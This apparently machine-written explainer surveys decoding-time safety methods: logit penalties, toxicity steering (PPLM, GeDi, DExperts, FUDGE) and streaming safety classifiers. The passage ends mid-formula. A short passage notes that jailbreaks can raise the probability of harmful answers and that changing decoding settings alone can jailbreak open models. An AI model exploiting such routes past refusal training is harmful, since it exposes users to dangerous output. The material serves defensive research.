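# Using a language model's next-token probabilities to check and steer its answers for safety

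## What a next-token distribution is and where a check can act

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a much simpler procedure then picks one. A developer can inspect those probabilities for signs of trouble, alter them to make harmful text less likely, or use them to decide whether to show the user an answer. Researchers first worked on toxic language. For example, *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) altered a model's scores to make toxic continuations rarer. Later work addressed dangerous requests and models trained to refuse them.

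### From prompt to probabilities

The software first splits the prompt into tokens. In English most tokens are roughly words. In other languages they tend to be smaller: Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. A neural network processes the sequence and produces a hidden state at the last position, a long vector of numbers that encodes the context. One more step turns this vector into scores. In the notation of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), slightly simplified, it is

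z = Wh + b,

where h is the hidden state, W a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and b a vector of constants. Each entry of z is a logit, the raw score of one token.

Logits can be any real numbers, negative ones included. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A toy vocabulary might have three tokens, "Sure", "Sorry" and "Maybe", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the next-token distribution, with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "Sure" changes the probabilities to about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The probabilities of "Sorry" and "Maybe" more than double even though their logits are unchanged, because the three probabilities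 must sum to 1.

Subtracting 2 from a token's logit multiplies its odds by e⁻², or about 0.14, whatever its starting probability. This can change which token is most likely when the top candidates are close, but it barely affects a confident prediction. "Sure" fell from 0.67 to 0.21, but a token with a probability of 0.999 would fall only to about 0.993.

Decoding turns these distributions into text by repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the context and running the network again. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44. Once "all" is appended, "the" has a probability of 0.77 in the next distribution. Decoding ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. Because each chosen token affects all later distributions, the first few tokens of an answer are especially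 important for safety.

### Sampling settings

The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one and tends to give generic, repetitive text. Most systems instead sample a token at random, in proportion to its probability. Three settings reshape the distribution before the draw.

Temperature is a number that divides every logit before softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales in the same way. For the toy vocabulary:

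| Setting | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits 2, 1, 0, no changes | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 subtracted from the logit of "Sure" | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Top-k with k = 2, or nucleus with p = 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) argued for cutting off the bottom of the distribution in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They found that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from that year, wrote incoherent text when they sampled from the full distribution. They blamed an unreliable tail of tens of thousands of tokens that were each very improbable but together came up too often. Keeping a fixed number of tokens, k, works badly because sometimes hundreds of next words are reasonable and sometimes only one is. The nucleus changes size with the distribution, typically ranging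 from one token to a thousand.

Developers usually choose these settings for fluency, but they also affect safety. If "Sorry" ranks below the cut-off, its probability drops to zero and the model cannot open with it. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely opening even more likely, whether it begins a refusal or a harmful answer.

### The probability of a whole text

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For "all the" in the example above, it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer, and 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.00003. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. The three toy tokens have log-probabilities of −0.41, −1.41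 and −2.41.

Any particular long harmful answer is extremely improbable, but a model may still be quite likely to give some harmful answer, because there are so many ways to word one. The probability of a single harmful text is therefore a poor measure of how likely the model is to answer harmfully.

Perplexity adjusts a text's probability for its length. For a text of n tokens with probability P, it is P^(−1/n), so lower values mean more predictable text. The 100-token text above has a perplexity of 1.11, and a text in which each token had a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. A low perplexity also doesn't indicate good writing. Holtzman and colleagues found that the most predictable text GPT-2 could produce was repetitive, and that human text was much less predictable.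 A check that treats surprising text as suspicious will therefore flag some ordinary human prose.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. For distributions q and p it is Σ q ln(q/p), the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over tokens drawn from q, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the toy example, penalizing "Sure" gives a KL divergence of 0.43 from the altered distribution to the original, and 0.47 in the other direction. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for producing text from language models, describes a common use of KL divergence in training. The training rewards preferred answers and subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. This penalty keeps the model from drifting far from the original as training increases the reward.

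Rejection sampling draws from a distribution that is easy to sample and accepts each draw with a probability chosen so that the accepted draws follow the desired distribution. In the simplest case, the acceptance rule is a pass-or-fail test. Welleck and colleagues give the example of drawing texts until one is valid JSON, a structured data format. The texts that pass keep their probabilities relative to one another. If 90% of draws pass, the procedure needs 1.1 draws on average. If 1% pass, it needs 100, and if none pass, it never stops.

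### What refusal training changes

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from instructions paired with suitable responses. For the last stage, preference alignment, developers collect pairs of continuations, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. Jurafsky and Martin show a pair for a user who asks how to embezzle money. The accepted continuation is a refusal that includes the statement that embezzlement is a felony, while the rejected one begins with advice about fake expense reports. Training adjusts the model's weights to make continuations like the accepted one more probable and those like the rejected one less probable.

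In the toy vocabulary, this training gives "Sorry" a high logit and "Sure" a low one whenever the request is harmful. Softmax still gives every token with a finite logit a probability above zero, so random sampling will sometimes pick "Sure" even if the model refuses 99% of the time. If the training goes too far or is badly targeted, "Sorry" also becomes more likely after harmless questions, which is called over-refusal.

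A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the attacker's aim as finding the prompt that maximizes the product of the token probabilities along a harmful answer. Xu and colleagues examined the next-token distributions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, open models from 2023, under several such attacks. Tokens that began a compliant answer dominated, but tokens that began a refusal were still among the most probable. The data support the interpretation that the attacks outweighed the effect of refusal training without erasing it. This is more modest than Xu and colleagues' own interpretation, that the model is inherently aware of the attack. Under either interpretation, the refusal tokens kept some probability that a decoding method could amplify.

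Changing a model's decoding settings can be enough to jailbreak it, even without an unusual prompt. Xu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Huang and others, who found that this worked on many open-source models.

### Reading, changing and gating

Every method in this field does at least one of three things with the probabilities. Reading means computing a number from them, such as the chance of a refusal, without changing the text. Changing, or steering, means altering the distribution before a token is drawn. Subtracting 2 from a logit is a small example, and some providers let customers do the same through a "logit bias" setting or a list of banned tokens. Gating means comparing a score with a threshold and then showing, stopping, redrawing or replacing the answer. Gating usually involves reading too, because it needs a score.

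What each operation can do depends on how much of the answer exists.

| Moment | Reading | Changing | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | Probability that the answer will open with a refusal | Raise or lower the logits of possible openings | Decline without writing anything |
| At each token | Log-probabilities so far, or a score for the partial answer | Adjust logits at every step | Stop midway, or go back and redraw |
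| After a full draft | Total log-probability or perplexity | Too late for this draft | Show, redraw or replace the answer |

Changing tokens one by one and gating on full drafts can have very different results, even when both target the same harm. Suppose an answer can open in two ways, A and B, each with probability 0.5. After A, 99% of continuations are harmful, and after B, 1% are. If a gate discards harmful drafts and redraws, only 1% of the answers it lets through open with A. If a filter instead bans harmful continuations as they come up, half the answers still open with A, because the opening itself isn't harmful, and the model then has to use the 1% of continuations that remain. This happens because, as Welleck and colleagues describe, a method that works left to right picks each token without knowing which tokens will follow. The gate avoids this problem, but in this example the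 user has to wait for two drafts on average.

### When the answer is streamed

Waiting for a check is a drawback because chat services commonly stream, meaning that they display tokens as the model produces them. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between holding the answer back until the check finishes, which adds delay, and showing tokens before then, which may let users read unsafe text. A check on the prompt alone avoids this choice because the prompt is complete before the answer starts.

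Most systems that companies and researchers have built for this problem run a separate classifier on the text and do not need the next-token distribution. They are still the best guide to when a check can act, because the timing is the same for any gate. For example, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock by default holds back one or more chunks of the answer and checks them before sending them on, so the user doesn't have to wait for the whole answer.

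A check can also stop an answer while the model is writing it. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) proposes a monitor that runs alongside the model, counts the tokens it classifies as harmful and ends the answer once the count reaches a preset limit. Anthropic's programming interface has had such cut-offs since the Claude 4 models. Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes them from errors returned when an input fails validation and from refusals that the model writes as ordinary text. When a classifier ends a stream, the software receives a successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, and some text may already have arrived. The developer then has to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the cut-off, or further refusals will follow.

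Figures from Kavumba and colleagues suggest that checking partial text instead of complete answers lowers a safety classifier's F1 score by roughly two or three points. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful answers a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers, has versions for complete answers and for streams. At 8 billion parameters, the strict version for complete answers averaged 83.6 over six benchmarks, and the strict streaming version averaged 80.4. StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues built, scored 81.9 at the same size. It estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer are, while the streaming Qwen3Guard is designed to detect the point at which the text has already become unsafe.

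StreamGuard raised the alarm on time for 92.6% of 813 unsafe answers, late for 2.5% and never for 4.9%. The figures for the streaming Qwen3Guard were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. An alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of the sentence that annotators had marked as unsafe, which in 91% of cases was the first sentence of the answer. A reader could therefore have seen nearly all of that sentence before a timely alarm. StreamGuard also flagged 4.5% of harmless answers in a test set chosen for its resemblance to unsafe material. In a live stream, each of those false positives would cut off a legitimate answer.

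## Making toxic words less likely (from 2019)

Early work on toxic language, such as insults, slurs and threats, was done on models like GPT-2 that had no refusal training. These models continued whatever text they received, and the continuation could turn abusive even when the opening was harmless.

### Banned words and fixed penalties

The simplest way to make toxic words less likely is to ban a list of them. The software sets the logit of each banned token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. A milder version subtracts a fixed amount from the logit, like the 2 subtracted from "Sure" in the earlier example.

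In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tried both approaches on GPT-2, using a test that later detoxification papers adopted. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each of four levels of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, which the model continues for up to 20 tokens. Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, then estimates the probability that the continuation is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

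The main measure, the toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. For GPT-2 it was 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. The figure is high because it reflects the worst of 25 attempts. If every prompt carried the same risk, a single continuation would have about a 2.6% chance of scoring 0.5 or more.

Banning a public list of profanity and slurs lowered the toxicity probability only from 0.48 to 0.43. Gehman and colleagues estimated from labeled text how strongly each token was associated with toxic and non-toxic writing, and shifted every logit accordingly, which brought the probability to 0.39. Further training on non-toxic text, which changes the model itself, brought it to 0.23.

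One reason a ban has a weak effect is that the same meaning can be worded in many ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studied this in multiple-choice questions. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if the options list the same country as "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability. The different names compete for a fixed amount of probability, and a rare name gets little of it even when the model strongly favors the concept. In another example, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" are equally good reasons for a bar to close, but their log-probabilities were about −16 and −20.

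Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "because". The ratio measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, so unusual wording no longer lowers its score. For every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3 they tested, this method had the best accuracy or tied for it on more than 60% of the datasets.

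*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) made the idea more precise. It defines the competition for an answer as the total probability of all its synonyms minus the probability of the listed wording, and sums this over the answers. The competition cannot change the model's choice if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options, so synonyms always take some probability but do not always cause an error.

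The same arithmetic applies, although these experiments did not involve bans. Suppose an insult has three wordings with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and harmless tokens share the other 0.4. Banning the most likely wording removes half of the insult's probability, but rescaling the rest to sum to 1 raises the other two wordings to 0.29 and 0.14. The chance of an insult therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.43 rather than 0.3.

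Words can have many meanings, so banning one also blocks its harmless uses, and it misses harm that ordinary words convey. Liu and colleagues give the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The next token "her" suggests violence much more strongly than "his", but no usable list could ban "her". Gehman and colleagues found that the innocuous prompts that led every model to produce toxic text often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase, such as "full of". If a banned token is only part of a word, the ban blocks every word the model would spell with it.

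### Steering through the hidden states

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, had already tried to move from controlling individual words to controlling topics. Their method, PPLM, starts with a function that scores text for the wanted attribute. For a topic, the score can be the log of the summed next-token probabilities of the words in a list. For toxicity, the score comes from a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input.

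Before generating each token, PPLM computes the gradient of the score, which is the direction of change in the model's stored internal states that would raise the score fastest. It shifts the states in that direction, usually 3 to 10 times, and then computes a new next-token distribution. To keep the text fluent, it also penalizes KL divergence between the new and original distributions and blends the two.

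Changing the hidden states also raised the probability of related words that were not on the list. Human raters found 46.9% of the steered passages on topic, compared with 11.1% of unsteered ones. When Dathathri and colleagues instead raised the probabilities of the listed words directly, 35.7% were on topic. In that same comparison, the full PPLM method, which also picks the best of several samples, reached 47.8%.

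PPLM cut the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6% after nonsense strings that attackers had optimized to provoke racist text. For ordinary one-word prompts, the share fell from 12% to 4% for "Jews" and from 10% to 6% for "Asians", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

PPLM also had the lowest toxicity probability in the tests by Gehman and colleagues, 0.17. But because each continuation took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 per prompt instead of 25. Drawing fewer continuations automatically lowers a worst-case measure like this one. With 25 independent draws, the figure could have been as high as 0.37.

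Two later tests of PPLM, both with 25 draws, gave different results. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used it to reduce their own model's toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.25. Liu and colleagues got almost no change on a larger GPT-2, from 0.520 to 0.518. How well PPLM works therefore appears to depend heavily on the model and settings, and it is very slow in either case.

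### Bayes' rule for every candidate token

A more direct approach is to ask, for each candidate token, how likely the text is to be non-toxic if that token comes next. Bayes' rule shows how to use the answer:

P(token | context, safe) = P(token | context) × P(safe | context, token) / P(safe | context).

The denominator is the same for all candidates, so steering means multiplying each token's original probability by the probability that the text is safe with that token added, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. This takes a lot of computation with an ordinary classifier, which would have to read the text once for every token in the vocabulary, typically 20,000 times or more, before the model could write a single token.

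Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, solved this by using a small language model as the classifier. They trained it on text with a label at the start, such as "toxic" or "non-toxic". At each step the small model runs twice, once with each label, and each run gives a probability for every possible next token. Bayes' rule turns the two sets of probabilities into a classification of every candidate:

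P(safe | text) = P(safe) P(text | safe) / [P(safe) P(text | safe) + P(toxic) P(text | toxic)],

where "text" includes the candidate token. GeDi then sets

new P(token) ∝ P(token | context) × P(safe | context, token)^ω.

When ω = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and larger values steer the text more strongly. GeDi also adjusts for the length of the text and removes some of the candidates least likely to be safe.

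Suppose the main model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The small model gives them 0.3 and 0.7 with the safe label, and 0.6 and 0.4 with the toxic label. If the two labels are equally likely beforehand, the tokens' probabilities of being safe are 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 and 0.7/1.1 = 0.64. With ω = 1, the new token probabilities are 0.44 and 0.56. With ω = 2, they are 0.29 and 0.71. With ω = 30, the usual setting, the first token's probability is almost zero.

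Comparing two labels also cancels whatever they have in common. A guide model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability whether the review is positive or negative, so the word gets no boost. This let Krause and colleagues use such a guide to control the tone of book chapters without turning them into reviews.

Human raters scored the toxicity of 100 samples from each system on a scale from 1 to 3. The average fell from 1.45 for the largest GPT-2 to 1.17 with GeDi, and linguistic quality did not drop. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the model alone and 3.116 for PPLM. FUDGE, a 2021 method, uses the same identity with a classifier that predicts from a partial text whether the finished text will have the attribute.

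### Experts and anti-experts

DExperts, the method of Liu and colleagues, skips the classification and combines three language models directly. The base model writes the text. The expert is a model tuned on non-toxic comments, and the anti-expert is one tuned on toxic comments. All three read the same context and produce logits, z, z⁺ and z⁻, and the next token comes from

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)),

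where α sets the strength. If the expert and anti-expert agree about all tokens, the difference is zero and the base distribution stays as it was.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of probabilities. A logit equals the log-probability of its token plus a constant that is the same for the whole vocabulary. The combined logit of a token is therefore

ln P + α(ln P⁺ − ln P⁻) + constant.

Softmax removes the constant and leaves

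new P ∝ P × (P⁺/P⁻)^α.

This example uses the same numbers as the GeDi example, with α = 2. The base model gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the expert gives 0.3 and 0.7, and the anti-expert gives 0.6 and 0.4. For the first token, the ratio P⁺/P⁻ is 0.5, its square is 0.25, and multiplying by the base probability of 0.6 gives 0.15. For the second token, the ratio is 1.75, its square is about 3.06, and multiplying by the base probability of 0.4 gives 1.225. Dividing both results by their sum, 1.375, gives new probabilities of about 0.11 and 0.89. GeDi with ω = 2 changed the probabilities less, to 0.29 and 0.71, because it multiplies by a probability, which cannot exceed 1, while the DExperts ratio has no upper limit.

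An unlimited ratio is risky for very improbable tokens. If the base model gives a nonsensical token a probability of one in a million and the expert gives it 1,000 times the probability that the anti-expert does, squaring the ratio fully offsets the base model's low probability. DExperts therefore applies nucleus sampling to the base model first, so the expert and anti-expert can reorder only the tokens that remain.

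Liu and colleagues trained the toxic model on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators marked as toxic, and the non-toxic model on 1.4 million comments that no annotator marked as toxic. They tested the methods on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and used a larger version of GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the continuations.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
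|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no steering | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 0.518 | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small expert and anti-expert | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.33 |

With large experts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.520 to 0.128. If all prompts carried the same risk, the chance for a single continuation would have fallen from about 2.9% to 0.5%. Perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4, a much smaller increase than GeDi's. Using the non-toxic expert alone only lowered the chance of at least one toxic continuation to 0.464, so most of the benefit comes from the contrast between the two tuned models.

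Human raters who compared single continuations of 120 prompts also judged DExperts to be less toxic 10% more often than GPT-2, and found the two equally fluent. This gap looks small next to the automatic scores, but most single GPT-2 continuations of harmless prompts aren't toxic, which leaves little room for a difference.

The method needs little data. An expert and an anti-expert, each trained on about 650 comments, lowered toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. Training took about three minutes on one graphics processor. The method also works without access to the base model's internals. OpenAI's interface to Ada, a version of GPT-3, returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Liu and colleagues reweighted those tokens and sampled from them, which reduced the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111.

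The main drawback is running two extra models for every token, which made GPT-2 Large two to three and a half times slower, depending on the extra models' size. Swapping the expert and anti-expert in the formula makes toxic text more likely. *SafeDecoding* later used an expert model to defend against jailbreaks.

### The cost to dialects and identity groups

All these methods learn what counts as toxic from labeled comments, so they also learn the mistakes in the labels. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured the consequences of these mistakes by applying four methods to a medium-sized GPT-2: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic.

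Their first test measured perplexity on existing tweets. One set contained non-toxic tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English, and a second expressed the same content in African-American English. A third contained 1,000 non-toxic tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". An ideal detoxification method would leave perplexity unchanged on all three sets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minority identities.

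Stronger steering widened the gap. Without detoxification, perplexity on African-American English was already about three times as high as on White-Aligned English. As Xu and colleagues raised GeDi's steering strength, ω, the ratio grew to almost 400. This doesn't mean the model's own text became hundreds of times worse, because perplexity rises enormously when a method nearly rules out a token that the tweet contains. At GeDi's usual ω of 30, perplexity was close to infinite, so they set ω to only 0.3 when comparing methods.

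A second test avoids this problem by having crowdworkers judge what the models write. The models continued 50 half-tweets in each dialect for 30 tokens, and three workers compared each continuation with one from unaltered GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations of African-American English were consistently worse in topic, fluency and style than those of White-Aligned English. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often when the prompt was in African-American English. The sample of 100 prompts is small, but the result agrees with the perplexity test.

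Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to two flaws in the training data. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Also, because many toxic comments attack minorities, the names of those groups appear unusually often in toxic text. A steering formula amplifies such patterns. If a word is four times as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert, DExperts with α = 2 divides its weight by 16, even if the sentence is harmless. Xu and colleagues did not test DExperts, but Liu and colleagues trained it on the same collection of comments.

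Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, found related problems in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They combined PPLM with filters that removed toxic documents from the training data and discarded toxic drafts. This lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01. Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, but after strong detoxification they judged most of the continuations that still had high automatic toxicity scores to be harmless. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might therefore remove more harmless text about gay people without removing much abuse.

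Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text about some groups. Before filtering, its loss (the average negative log-probability per token) was almost the same for sentences about female and male actors, at 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women, and more for African-American English than for White-Aligned English. Because these gaps come from changes to the training data, they support the explanation by Xu and colleagues but aren't direct evidence about token-by-token steering.

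The automatic scorer can also exaggerate differences between dialects. After detoxification, the toxicity probability was 0.22 for prompts in African-American English and 0.14 for prompts in White-Aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference within the margin of error.

Bias can also have little effect on loss. Welbl and colleagues show that filtering finished drafts can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where ε is the filter's lowest probability of accepting a text and n is the text's length in tokens. A filter could reject 99% of 100-token texts about women and raise their loss by no more than 0.046 per token. So although a large gap in loss is evidence of bias, a small gap doesn't rule it out.

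The proposed fixes concern the data more than the formulas. Xu and colleagues suggest better annotation procedures, more detailed labels, and training methods that resist misleading correlations, though they note that existing methods for resisting such correlations were far from perfect. Welbl and colleagues chose not to use a 2019 annotation procedure that prompts annotators to consider the writer's likely race and dialect. They argued that a speaker may safely reclaim a slur, but that a language model has no identity that would make the same usage safe.

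### Word statistics without training

Recent work has returned to fixed adjustments of individual tokens. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, propose a method called SWAI that needs labeled text but no additional model. It counts how often each token occurs in text with the wanted property and in other text, takes the logarithm of the ratio of the odds, and divides by an estimate of the statistical error:

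score = ln(odds in wanted text / odds in other text) / √(1/c₁ + 1/c₂),

where c₁ and c₂ are the two counts. Slight smoothing keeps the formula usable when a count is zero. A token that occurs 400 times in 100,000 tokens of wanted text and 100 times in as much other text scores about 12.4. If it occurs 4 times and once, the ratio is the same but the score is only about 1.2, because such small counts could easily be chance.

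At each step, SWAI takes the 100 most probable tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This multiplies their odds against the other candidates by about 4.5. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, favoring only the second token would change them to about 0.25 and 0.75. Looking up the scores takes almost no time, but unlike the ratio in DExperts, a token's score never changes with the context.

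On Llama 3.1 8B, a model without instruction tuning, SWAI produced the requested reading level in 84.5% of rewritten news articles, compared with 37.1% for prompting alone, as judged by GPT-4o. The choice of tokens mattered, since using the table for advanced text when the target was elementary-level text cut the success rate from 91.7% to 9.5%.

The evidence on toxicity is weaker. An and colleagues measured whether the output matched a requested label, and one of the labels was "toxic". SWAI matched the label in 78.3% of cases, but the judge considered only 38.5% of the texts that were supposed to be toxic to be so. Neither figure measures how much SWAI would reduce toxicity in ordinary use, so they can't be compared with the fall from 0.520 to 0.128 for DExperts. An and colleagues also report 76.9% for DExperts in their own comparison, but they appear to have used different kinds of averages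 for the two methods, so the small difference is hard to interpret.

The table of toxic tokens also shows that tokens still don't match concepts exactly. The highest-scoring token is "you", followed by an expletive and a quotation mark. "Her" is sixth, and "black", "woman" and "women" are all in the top 50. Steering toward non-toxic text would therefore tend to favor other words over these, even in harmless sentences. The evaluation covers reading level, politeness and toxicity, but not the effects on dialects or on text about minorities that Xu and colleagues measured five years earlier. An and colleagues warn that the same procedure can make text more toxic, and that this requires only labeled examples and access to the logits.

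## Judging a token by where the answer is heading (from 2021)

The detoxification methods described so far mostly judge a candidate token by the text up to and including that token. But a token that looks harmless can still make a harmful ending likely, like opening A in the earlier example. From 2021 on, researchers developed methods that score each candidate by the answer it is likely to lead to.

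### Why filtering one token at a time distorts the result

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that writes three digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Exactly one digit must be 1. The sequences 001, 010 and 100 satisfy this rule, and the model gives all three the same probability. Drawing sequences at random from the model and discarding the invalid ones would therefore produce each a third of the time.

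A local filter removes a digit only if no valid ending remains after it. Both 0 and 1 pass as the first digit, so half of the sequences start with 1. These can only continue with 00, so 100 has a probability of 1/2. Sequences that start with 0 have two valid endings, so 001 and 010 get 1/4 each. Every output satisfies the rule, but 100 comes up twice as often as each of the others, when all three should be equally likely.

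The error arises at the first digit. After a 0, two of the four possible endings are valid, but after a 1, only one is. Multiplying each digit's probability of 1/2 by its chance of a valid ending gives 1/4 and 1/8, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 2/3 and 1/3. Sequences that start with 0 then split evenly between 001 and 010, so each of the three valid sequences has a probability of 1/3.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe the general result that token-by-token sampling is exact if the software weights each candidate token by the expected score of the finished text. Computing that expectation is usually infeasible, because the number of possible endings grows exponentially with length.

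Loula and colleagues instead correct the distortion during generation. Their program writes several texts in parallel with a local filter and weights each text by the product of the shares of probability the filter kept at each step. For 100, the filter removes nothing at the first digit and half at each of the other two, so the weight is 1/4. For 001 and 010, it removes half only at the last digit, so the weight is 1/2. Multiplying these weights by the filtered probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 gives 1/8 for all three sequences. The program regularly drops texts with low weights and copies those with high weights. The correction becomes exact only as the number of parallel texts grows.

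This approach works well for computer code and database queries, where software can check partial text against a grammar. No grammar separates safe answers from harmful ones, so most of the safety methods below learn from examples how an unfinished answer is likely to end.

### The value function

The value function gives the probability that the finished answer will be safe, assuming that the original model writes the rest:

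V(prompt, answer so far) = P(finished answer is safe | prompt, answer so far).

Before the first token, V is the model's overall chance of answering the prompt safely, written p below. After the last token, V is 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if it isn't. Until then, V equals the average of its possible next values, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If one token has a probability of 0.6 and leads to a value of 0.5, and another has a probability of 0.4 and leads to 0.9, V is currently 0.66. An average can't exceed all the values in it, so at every step at least one next token keeps V the same or raises it.

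In the earlier example, opening A has a value of 0.01 and opening B has a value of 0.99. If we multiply their equal probabilities by these values and rescale, 1% of answers open with A, the same share as with a gate on full drafts.

The value depends on the model as well as the text. One model might almost always complete a half-finished answer with a warning, while another might complete the same answer with something dangerous. The value also depends on who or what decides whether a finished answer is safe.

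### Learning from unfinished texts

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to make this kind of prediction for any attribute of a finished text. They took complete texts labeled by whether they had the attribute, cut each one off at every possible point, and gave every fragment the label of the full text. The classifier learns from these fragments how often texts with a given beginning end up with the attribute.

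As the model writes, FUDGE applies Bayes' rule again by multiplying each candidate token's probability by the classifier's estimate and rescaling the results to sum to 1. To save time, it does this only for the 200 most probable tokens.

The clearest test was poetry. GPT-2 Medium received the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write a second line that had ten syllables in the right rhythm, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned on the task and 0% for both PPLM and unsteered GPT-2. In one case, the line had to rhyme with "fear" and already had seven syllables, so "clear" would have come too early. FUDGE chose "pretty" instead, which left room for "clear" as the tenth syllable.

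The steered lines were less fluent, with a perplexity of 71 compared with 44 for unsteered GPT-2. Yang and Klein also note that FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute, because the classifier makes mistakes and the best token may not be among the top 200. Their other tests covered topics and the formality of translations. A program labeled the training data for the poetry test unambiguously by checking rhyme and meter, but labels for safety are less reliable.

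### Trading safety against distance from the original model

FUDGE's formula has no setting for how strongly to steer. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, added one by treating each token as a trade-off. A good next-token distribution should have a high average value, but it should also stay close to the original model's, because large departures tend to damage the text. For an original distribution P and a new distribution q, they maximize

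J(q) = λ Σ q(token) V(token) − KL(q ‖ P),

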